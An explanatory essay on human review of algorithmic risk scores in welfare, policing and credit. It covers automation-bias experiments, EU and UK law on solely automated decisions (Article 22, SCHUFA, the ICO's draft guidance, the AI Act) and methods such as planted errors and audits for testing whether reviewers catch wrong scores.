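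Clerks sometimes disagreed in an easier way, by choosing answers that would change the result. A clerk who wanted someone in profile II could select a different one of the 22 obstacles to get that profile, with no justification needed. The figure of below 4% misses these cases, much as VioGén's agreement rate misses the judgements that police officers make when they fill in the form, so it understates how often clerks disagreed with the computer, though nobody knows by how much. The workaround may have helped some people, but it also put misleading answers into the records and made the software look more acceptable to the clerks than it was.

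*How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system, divides the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on software and neglected the setting in which they work. The Polish case supports this, since a clerk could find profiling useless and still have good reasons not to change the profile.

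Unemployed people had even less power than the clerks. Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2016), Poland's human rights commissioner, objected that the statute gave people no way to contest their profile, although the constitution guarantees a right to appeal decisions. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation that had gathered statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people, also called for a right of appeal. Many people complained through administrative law, according to AlgorithmWatch. A regular appeals process would have helped the clerks too, because successful appeals could have shown them which profiles were wrong. The government withdrew the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against it on data-protection grounds.

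### Failing to look, or looking and following anyway

Some reviewers have the time and freedom to disagree with a wrong score but follow it anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In weak automation bias, a reviewer doesn't look at accessible evidence that contradicts the system. In strong automation bias, the reviewer knows about the evidence but still follows the system. For example, a bank statement might clear a claimant of fraud. A reviewer who never opens it shows weak bias. A reviewer shows strong bias if she reads the statement, sees that it clears the claimant, and still stops his payments because the score is high. More time might help the first reviewer but probably not the second.

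Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students use a simulated prescribing system, in an experiment that has been cited as an example of weak bias. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no advice. One reason was that the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

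Their example of strong bias is the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. The experts made 560 estimates with AI help, and in 67 of them they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their earlier assessment. In 38 of those cases (the 7% of all estimates reported earlier), they replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. In the other 29, the switch made them more accurate.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the system deserves, however unsure the user is. This answers the objection that those experts were being sensible, because someone who is unsure of her own estimate has good reason to trust a system that is usually right, and will sometimes be unlucky. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. He knows that the scoring system's data contain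 too few people with such incomes, yet he accepts its "high-risk" label because the system has usually been right.

The reply works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the score, but it is less convincing for the pathologists. They may have had no way to tell the 38 harmful switches from the 29 helpful ones, so only someone who knew the right answers could call just the 38 biased.

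An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues is better evidence that strong bias exists. Participants in a trust game saw another player's record and judged whether he would cooperate. Among those who thought he was very unlikely to, 6% cooperated with him when they received no advice, and 44% did when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect. The game is artificial, but participants who followed the AI acted against their own reading of the evidence.

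Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a form of negligence. Strong bias troubles them because they think a person who makes a grave decision about somebody owes that person a justification based on the facts of the case. The system's usual accuracy doesn't provide one if the decision-maker has seen evidence that the system is wrong this time. They suggest that an error made by deferring to the system despite such evidence is morally worse than the same error by a fully automated system.

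That last claim is debatable. The claimant loses the same money either way, and a fully automated system would have given him no chance of somebody noticing the bank statement. But an agency that promises human judgement and then defers to the algorithm also wrongs him by misleading him about how it reached the decision.

### Who answers for a wrong score

A reviewer may get the blame when a system fails, even if she has little control over her working conditions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites Elish's 2019 account of a long-standing pattern in which people blame the operator for a technical system's failure, although more powerful people made the decisions that led to it.

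Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such policies make it easier for agencies and vendors to praise the software when things go well and blame the human reviewer when things go wrong. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted an algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise. When the public became concerned, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that a human had to review.

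Green's main example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a clearly incorrect facial-recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors had chosen to develop and use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

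The 96% error rate seems to reflect badly on everybody involved. If 24 out of 25 matches are wrong, it is hard to defend an officer who makes an arrest on a match alone, and just as hard to defend a chief who gives officers such a tool without making sure they look for other evidence first. Disciplining the detective did not rule out holding the chief responsible, and the real complaint is that only the detective faced consequences.

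Green's examples show that leaders can use human oversight as an excuse. They don't show how often leaders do this, or that leaders would accept more responsibility without rules on oversight. He also argues that even effective oversight would leave leaders less accountable, because it would make the decision to adopt a tool harder to criticise. That is true, but if reviewers caught most of the errors, one of the main reasons to criticise the tool would be gone. Objections that don't depend on errors, such as those to surveillance, would remain. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before using it.

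It is also worth keeping a named person in charge of each decision, even if she controls little else, because a claimant can ask her for reasons, show her a document she has missed and complain about her if she ignores it. He can't do this with a score, and the company that sold the software usually has no duty to talk to him. If a decision-maker owes people a justification, as Jovchevski and colleagues suggest, there has to be somebody who can give one.

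The value of having a named person depends on what that person can do. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as review by somebody with the competence and authority to change the output. Polish clerks formally had that authority, and unemployed people could talk to them in person. But unemployed people had no right to appeal if a clerk refused to change their profile, and officials at a ministry in Warsaw had decided how many people should go into each profile.

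A claimant therefore needs a reviewer who is accountable for the decision and managers who are accountable for the conditions in which she makes it. The reviewer with 2.1 minutes per claim could reasonably have to explain why she ignored a bank statement at the top of the file, but she shouldn't be blamed for missing a forged document that would have taken half an hour to check. Only managers can hire seven more reviewers or reduce the number of flags, so they should be accountable for the mistakes that result if they do neither.

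## What the law counts as a human decision

Many legal safeguards against automated judgements, such as the right to ask for a human to review the decision, apply only when a decision is solely automated. A reviewer who has no time to check a score can't do much for the person it describes, but if the law counts her as having taken part in the decision, that person loses those safeguards.

There is a sensible reason to limit the right to human review to automated decisions, since people whose cases an official has already considered properly need it less. But suppose an agency suspends 1,000 benefit claims because of their fraud scores. If it admits that software made the decisions, all 1,000 claimants can ask for human review. If it instead pays someone to click "confirm" 1,000 times, and the law accepts this as a human decision, none of them has that right, even though the scores determined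 the outcome both times. They may still have an ordinary appeal.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives employers two options. They can involve a human meaningfully in a decision, which takes it outside the rules on automation, or they can automate it fully and apply the safeguards.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

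A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that assess someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The EU now has a similar rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one.

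An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police work on crime.

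European regulators agreed in 2017 that an automated decision still falls under Article 22 if a person gives it only a token review. They expected the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. This is a good principle, but the case that led to the largest penalty under Article 22 so far did not test it.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the deactivations counted as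 automated because of a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the regulator is right about the facts, this case was easy to decide. It would have been harder if a reviewer had approved each deactivation while paying little attention, and the fine is little guide to how a court would treat that kind of review.

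### When the score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related way of avoiding Article 22 in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had turned down a German woman after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

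If that argument had succeeded, she might not have got an explanation from anyone, because only the lender would have counted as making a decision, and it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The court held instead that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

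The judgment matters for any agency that buys scores from a company, because the company can no longer rely on somebody else having the final say. It is about credit scores and contracts, so applying it to a score that a vendor sells to a benefits office would extend it, though the reasoning seems to fit.

The court did not define "strongly". Agreement rates are as hard to interpret here as in the studies of reviewers, because a bank that refuses 97% of applicants with low scores may be reacting to the unpaid debts that lowered the scores rather than to the scores themselves. Unlike in those studies, the applicant's legal rights depend on how strongly the bank relied on the score.

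### What the person can find out

In February 2025 the court explained how much an organisation has to reveal about an automated decision. The case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't use it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one unpaid bill instead of three. A company that considers part of the answer a trade secret must show that part to the regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. According to Rijo, in May of that year an Austrian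 court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

Such an explanation could expose some of the faults described earlier. A parent who learned that dual nationality had raised her fraud score could object to that specifically. But this right, too, applies only to people subject to automated decisions under Article 22. If an organisation persuades a court that its official really decided the case, it may not owe the same explanation of the score the official saw.

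### A proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The main change concerns contracts. A lender that automates its refusals currently has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, which is difficult if its staff could assess the applications themselves. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a compromise text under which the lender would not have to show that only software could make the decision.

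The compromise would keep Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. It does not address which reviews are meaningful. The change would matter less to a benefits office than to a bank, because a public body usually relies on a law rather than a contract.

The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October, as announced in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the wording may have changed since the April note. Talks with the European Parliament can start only after Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a text.

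### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* quotes the ICO's description of this as a move from a prohibition "to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter conditions still apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

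Under the new law, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far profiling was used to reach the decision. The ICO takes profiling seriously because it is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge. So the more a decision rests on a risk score, the harder it should be for an agency to show that a person took it, though the law doesn't specify how much harder.

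The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains parallel rules for the police, but they cover only decisions with adverse effects. The police can also withhold the safeguards, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect then depends entirely on that review and may never hear about it.

Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a certain type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out very short reviews, or to declare that they count.

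For now the most detailed account of the test is the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO lists five things that the human should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
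- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These conditions must hold for every decision, so an agency can't check a sample of cases and claim human involvement in all of them. The review also has to come before the decision takes effect. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. The Polish job-centre clerks described earlier would have needed to do more than enter the answers; they would have had to use their power to change the resulting profile, or at least consider using it.

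The draft is weaker on borderline cases. In its example of a review that passes, a human resources manager looks at an employee's clocking-in data and then issues a warning for lateness. The ICO doesn't specify how long she spent reviewing the data or whether she asked why the employee was late. Almost any review would pass if reading the software's own data were enough.

An earlier summary of guidance from the ICO and its European counterparts expected reviewers to weigh additional factors, a requirement missing from the ICO's new list. The requirement was useful because, in the child protection studies, what the caller had just reported was often the best reason to depart from a score, and the score didn't include it. The ICO could restore the requirement in the final version, since it describes the list as non-exhaustive.

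The ICO was still calling that version of the guidance "forthcoming" on 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *Technology* page gives the publication date as winter 2026. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, but it should not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Agencies could use the help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations involve humans inconsistently.

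### Which decision did the human take?

A promise of human involvement can apply to one decision without covering another. The ICO warns in *What is ADM?* (2026) that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a human took part at the right point.

DWP's promise of a human decision on benefit claims covers only what happens after a claim is selected for review. The ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached by analysis that may influence what happens to someone, so selecting a claim probably counts as one. Whether the selection has a significant effect depends on what follows. A request for two payslips probably isn't significant. If the agency suspends payments as soon as the model selects a claim, the effect is clearly significant, and an official who examines the file three weeks later is too late to prevent it.

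The ICO counts approving a benefit as a legal effect. DWP's automatic approvals of benefit advances may therefore be solely automated decisions, even though the people who get the money are unlikely to complain.

Software that only applies a simple rule is an exception. A till that rejects a payment card makes no decision of its own if a person has already decided which cards the shop accepts. The same might be true of software that flags bank accounts with savings above a fixed limit. The exception is reasonable for payment cards, but a simple rule applied to bad data can do as much harm as a score, as it did when HMRC used travel records that were missing return flights.

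### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the main duties depend on what a system is for, not on whether a human makes the final decision. The Act classifies many uses as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing whether somebody will reoffend. Systems that only do minor or preparatory work can be exempt, unless they profile people. Adding a human reviewer to a system that profiles people therefore doesn't remove the duties the way it can under Article 22 of the GDPR.

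Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses. When a system identifies people remotely by face or other biometric features, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt the police and immigration authorities.

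Awareness of automation bias is a fairly modest aim, because a reviewer can have it and still get only two minutes per case. Article 26 is more practical. It requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a court could well decide that support includes time. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's part in a decision, even when the decision is not solely automated.

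The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for uses like these until 2 December 2027. The member states gave the change final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. For example, a police force could not use AI to rank a town's residents by their risk of committing burglary using only their age, address and family background. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A detective who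 has camera footage of a suspect leaving a burgled house could therefore use software to help assess whether the suspect was involved.

The exception is better than a simple requirement for a human in the loop, because it requires facts as well as a person. A detective's hunch about the resident ranked first would not be enough. But the word "solely" leaves a gap here too. If a tool predicts reoffending without relying solely on profiling, the Act treats it as high-risk instead of banning it, so a tool that also uses someone's criminal record may well be legal. EPV-R, the Basque police form, probably isn't an AI system under the Act, since an officer adds up points that people have assigned.

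### A judge who had to give other reasons

American courts have approached the problem through the right to a fair hearing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court heard the case of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The commercial tool COMPAS rated him as high-risk on all its scales, and the judge referred to this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the secret formula, that his scores were based on data about groups, and that they took account of his sex.

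He lost. The court held that a judge may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether the offender can safely stay in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court also required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores rely on group data, and that some studies had raised questions about whether the tool overrates the risk of minority offenders.

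Requiring independent reasons is a useful test because a judge who has merely copied the score will struggle to give them. But a judge could still be swayed by a high score and then find respectable reasons in a long criminal record, without realising that she would have been more lenient if the score had been low. From the warnings, she learns that she should be careful, but not how much to adjust the score or in which direction. The court was also reassured that the trial judge would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, which is hard for anyone, including the judge, to know.

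### English law and the closed mind

English administrative law offers another way to challenge a decision, whether or not it was automated. If a statute gives discretion to an official, she must use it. If a public body applies its own policy so rigidly that nobody can persuade it to make an exception, it has "fettered" its discretion, and a court can quash the decision.

The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, reached the House of Lords in 1970. A ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25, and British Oxygen wanted grants for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The Lords ruled that a ministry handling many applications may adopt a firm rule as long as its officials are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. British Oxygen lost because the ministry had listened to it before turning it down.

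By analogy, a benefits agency could lawfully have a policy of suspending benefits when a score exceeds 80, but it could not lawfully require staff to ignore a claimant who rang up with a bank statement explaining the suspicious payment. The analogy is imperfect because an official can read and argue with a policy, while a score may come with no reasons, which if anything makes the official more likely to have a closed mind.

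The rule against fettering applies only where the official has a choice, so it does not help if the law dictates the result. The claimant has to bring a judicial review, usually within three months. If the claim succeeds, the court will normally send the case back, and the agency may reach the same decision again after considering it properly.

### Forty seconds per flag

A hypothetical official at a benefits agency spends 40 seconds on each fraud flag and confirms 98% of them. When she clicks "confirm", the agency suspends the claimant's payments. In a seven-hour day without breaks, she would confirm about 617 of 630 flags and clear the other 13.

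Neither figure proves that her review is a sham. If each flag means that a claimant's name appears in the register of deaths, 40 seconds may be enough to compare two dates of birth, and 98% of the flags may be right. But if each flag is a model's prediction that the claimant secretly lives with a partner, and the file contains 30 pages of tenancy documents, messages and bank statements, nobody can weigh that evidence in 40 seconds. A court should therefore ask what she would need to read to disagree with a flag, and whether she had time to read it.

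In the second version, the suspensions would probably count as solely automated under the ICO's draft. She cleared 13 flags, so she has the authority to disagree, and she may have had excellent training. But the test applies to each decision separately, and she can't have taken the relevant data into account in most of the other 617 cases. The heavy reliance on profiling also counts against the agency.

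The consequences depend on the country. In Britain, automation alone would not make the suspensions unlawful, but the agency would have to tell claimants about the automated decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. If it had skipped these steps because it believed the official was making the decisions, it would have broken the law. If the model used health data, which is quite likely in a benefits office, the agency would also have to meet the stricter conditions.

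In an EU country, the same suspensions would breach Article 22 unless a law authorised them and contained suitable safeguards. If a private company had supplied the scores, claimants could argue under SCHUFA that the company itself had made automated decisions about them, and demand an explanation from it. From December 2027 the system would probably also be high-risk under the AI Act, regardless of the quality of the official's review. The agency would then have to explain how an official with 40 seconds per case has the support that oversight requires.

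The *Loomis* test doesn't bind a benefits office, but a supervisor there could run a similar check by picking ten of the 617 confirmed flags and asking the official to justify each suspension without mentioning the score. The decision may really be hers if she can point to a tenancy agreement or a bank statement, but it is hard to see what she contributed if she can say only that the software flagged the claim.

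The claimant will find any of this difficult to prove, because he has only a letter stating that an official has suspended his payments, while the agency holds the records of how long she spent and how often she disagreed. The ICO wants organisations to record how a human was involved in each decision, but an entry that reads "reviewed by an official" would be true of all 630 cases. A log showing when she opened the file, which documents she looked at and when she clicked "confirm" would give him evidence he could use in court.

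## How to design and test a human review

A log can show that an official opened a bank statement before she confirmed a fraud flag, but not whether she would have noticed if the statement cleared the claimant. An agency can find that out by giving her cases where it already knows the score is wrong. It can also redesign the review so that she is more likely to notice. Experiments support some of the designs researchers have suggested, but all of these designs take extra time or risk causing other mistakes.

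### Deciding before seeing the score

One remedy is to have the reviewer read the file and record her own judgement before she sees the score. This also makes it possible to measure how much the score influenced her. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if someone's first judgement already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on it.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this on 150 people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements, and rated the probability that the defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also rated each case, and its rating contradicted the witnesses in the last one. Half of the participants gave their judgement before seeing the AI's rating and half after.

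In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first got the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. But those who judged first then saw the rating and could confirm or change it. Only 43% of them gave the right answer at this stage, compared with 34% of the other group when it faced the same choice, and this difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the two groups did almost equally well when they confirmed or changed the AI's ratings. About 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right.

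Of the 74 people who judged first in the original experiment, only ten ended up endorsing the AI's wrong rating, while 32 gave the right answer. The other 32 must have settled on "medium", which agreed with neither the AI nor the witnesses. An agency that checked only for full agreement with wrong scores would miss this partial deference, even though a claimant whom a reviewer moves from low to medium risk may well be investigated.

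Recording a first judgement therefore seems to protect that judgement from the score's influence, but not the final decision. An agency could respond by sending the case to another person whenever the first judgement and the score disagree, instead of letting the reviewer change her judgement to match the score. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which the human decides first, the software provides a second opinion and a third party settles disagreements.

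The main drawback is the time the reviewer needs to assess every file properly before she gets any help. She may also lose some of the benefit of good advice. In the first experiment, 63% of the people who saw the AI's rating first were right about both cases that it rated correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone, though this difference disappeared in the second experiment. The participants were also members of the public judging invented cases. Real caseworkers in Douglas County saw the score last and used the delay to find reasons to dismiss it.

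### Making people stop and think

Doctors and pilots have long used routines that interrupt quick, intuitive reasoning. Researchers call these routines cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mentions checklists, pauses during diagnosis and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three of them on an online task. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice. The table shows how often participants picked out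 the right ingredient.

| | All questions | Questions on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forced to click, wait or decide first | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong.

Forcing participants to stop and think didn't improve their accuracy overall, so they probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The table implies that they got roughly 67% of those questions right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. If those rates held with other software, forcing would raise accuracy from about 40% to 47% when half the suggestions were wrong, but lower it from about 66% to 63% when only a tenth were. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but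 an agency should probably find out how often its software is wrong before it decides to slow its staff down.

None of the three methods clearly beat the others, and the button is the cheapest. But an official who has to click it 200 times a day may soon do so without thinking, and a 15-minute experiment can't show whether that happens.

Participants found the forced versions more complex to use. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked their system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Asking staff which screen they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one. But an agency can't ignore their complaints, because too much interruption makes a task more mentally demanding and can worsen performance.

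### Explanations that people can check

Many policies call for software to explain its scores in the hope that reviewers will spot flawed reasoning, but an explanation can also make a wrong score more convincing.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who didn't, whether it came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted passages. With the bare label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 76%. When the label came with only written reasoning, tutors no longer had a significant advantage.

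In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, explanations reduced over-reliance, and they helped most when the task was hard and the explanation was simple. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the briefing on human oversight that discussed Durham's tool, cites the study.

An explanation's usefulness may depend on whether it makes the score easier to check. "The claimant's spending resembles that of a couple" sounds sensible but gives the reviewer nothing to look up. If the explanation is "The claimant and another man gave the same home address in March", she can check two documents, one of which might be wrong. An agency should test its explanations on wrong scores before using them, because almost any explanation seems good when the score is right.

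### Withholding uncertain scores

Software can also withhold a score when its prediction is too uncertain, leaving the reviewer to decide by herself. This might do little harm where staff already ignore middling scores, as the teams in Douglas County did. But it can lead to more missed cases, as it did in the experiment on clinicians mentioned earlier. A reviewer could easily mistake a blank space for an all-clear, so the screen should state that the software produced no result. She also needs enough time to assess the case from scratch.

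Buçinca and colleagues tested a milder version, in which the AI gave its suggestion and showed its confidence whenever that was low. People who saw these warnings did not do significantly better than people who saw only the suggestion and explanation.

Withholding a score also works only if the software can detect its own uncertainty. The EDPS warns against assuming that it can, and adds that even a system that detects uncertainty won't refer the case to a person unless its designers have made it do so. In the EDPS's example, benefits software alerts an official when a claimant's declared income conflicts with official records. That uncertainty is fairly easy to detect because the conflict is visible in the data. HMRC's travel data contained no sign that return journeys were missing.

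### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the score

If a score has misled one reviewer, somebody who hasn't seen it may still catch the error. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with serious effects, such as withdrawing someone's funds.

In the benefits office imagined earlier, the first reviewer left 4,900 honest claims and 1,440 fraudulent ones flagged. Suppose an equally skilled colleague checks these 6,340 claims without knowing the score or what the first reviewer decided, and either of them can clear a claim. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the colleague will clear another 2,450 honest claims, which raises the share of flags that are correct from 23% to 35%. He will also clear another 144 fraudulent claims. At 15 minutes per claim, the checks will take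 1,585 hours.

The gain depends on the two reviewers judging independently. If both see the same score and are persuaded by it, the second reviewer may clear hardly anyone. Hiding the score helps, but both could still make the same mistakes, for example if they had learned the same incorrect rule about lodgers. The EDPS documents recommend second reviewers but don't estimate how many more errors they would catch, so an agency would do well to try the idea on a few hundred cases first.

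An organisation could save money by using a second reviewer only when the first reviewer's initial judgement conflicts with the score, or when a wrong decision would do serious harm. The first rule would miss cases in which the reviewer and the software independently made the same mistake.

### Training on known errors

Training often consists of telling staff how the software works and warning them that it can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that such a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people picked up. But the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, so the result may not apply to officials who hear the same warning every year.

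Showing reviewers actual failures is probably better than giving them a general instruction to be careful. The EDPS recommends that training include cases in which the software was wrong, and cites research on industrial process control in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. A benefits office could use flags that tribunals had overturned, which would teach officials where the software goes wrong, for instance with shared addresses. A general instruction could turn them into the sceptical reviewers described earlier, who correct more wrong scores but also reject more right ones.

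Green cites research showing that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. Training also goes out of date. If a software update fixes a problem with shared addresses but introduces one with foreign bank accounts, staff trained on the old version will be looking for the wrong error.

### Planting wrong scores

An agency can't tell from these experiments how well its own reviewers will do. To measure that, it can take closed cases in which the truth is known, disguise them, attach wrong scores and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work.

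The EDPS checklist recommends that agencies regularly plant anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond, as long as this doesn't harm the people in the files or the operators' work. A planted benefit claim must therefore not be connected to a live payment. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts an image of a fictional weapon into the X-ray of a real bag at unpredictable intervals and then tells the screener whether she spotted it.

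Suppose a reviewer catches all 30 planted errors. Her true miss rate could still be above zero, because a person who misses a few errors in every hundred will often catch 30 in a row. If her miss rate is m, and her chance of missing each error is independent of the rest, then:

probability of catching all 30 = (1 − m)³⁰

A reviewer who misses 10% of errors has only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30 planted errors. If she catches them all, the agency can therefore be 95% confident that her miss rate is below about 10%. By the rule of three, the upper limit after n planted errors with no misses is roughly 3/n, which gives 3% for 100 errors and 1% for 300. If she misses three of the 30, the best estimate of her miss rate is 10%, but anything from about 2% to 27% is plausible.

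A reviewer who rejects every flag would also catch all 30 planted errors, so the agency has to plant cases with correct scores too. It then has to report both how often she overrides wrong scores and how often she overrides correct ones.

The planted errors should also vary. Misspellings were much easier to catch than broken rules in Beck's experiment, so a test made up of misspelled names would overstate how well reviewers catch errors in general. But dividing the 30 errors among three types leaves only ten of each. If the reviewer catches all ten of one type, her miss rate for that type could still be as high as 26%. An agency that wants a more precise miss rate for each type needs a bigger test, or has to pool the results of several reviewers and accept a rate for the office rather than for each person.

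The agency also has to decide how quickly to run the test. If half of the files on Monday morning contain errors, reviewers will notice and become unusually careful. If each reviewer gets one planted case with an error and one without every working day, 30 of each will take six weeks. At 15 minutes per case, the test will use 15 hours of each reviewer's time. The agency should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. If most reviewers miss the same error, the fault probably lies in the screen, the training or the workload, and disciplining one of them won't fix it.

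### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

Planted cases are somewhat artificial, so an agency should also check real decisions, including those in which the reviewer accepted the score.

Imagine that an office has confirmed 9,500 flags and overridden 500. Auditors pick 200 of each at random and reassess the files without seeing the scores or the original decisions. They agree with 160 of the 200 overrides, or 80%, and find that 20 of the 200 confirmed flags were wrong, or 10%. Applied to all 10,000 flags, these rates give:

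| | Reviewer overrode the flag | Reviewer confirmed the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flag was wrong | 400 | 950 |
| Flag was right | 100 | 8,550 |

An audit of the overrides alone would have found that reviewers were right 80% of the time. The full table shows that they caught only 400 of the 1,350 wrong flags (30%) and overrode 1% of the correct ones, so the office's problem is that reviewers override too few flags.

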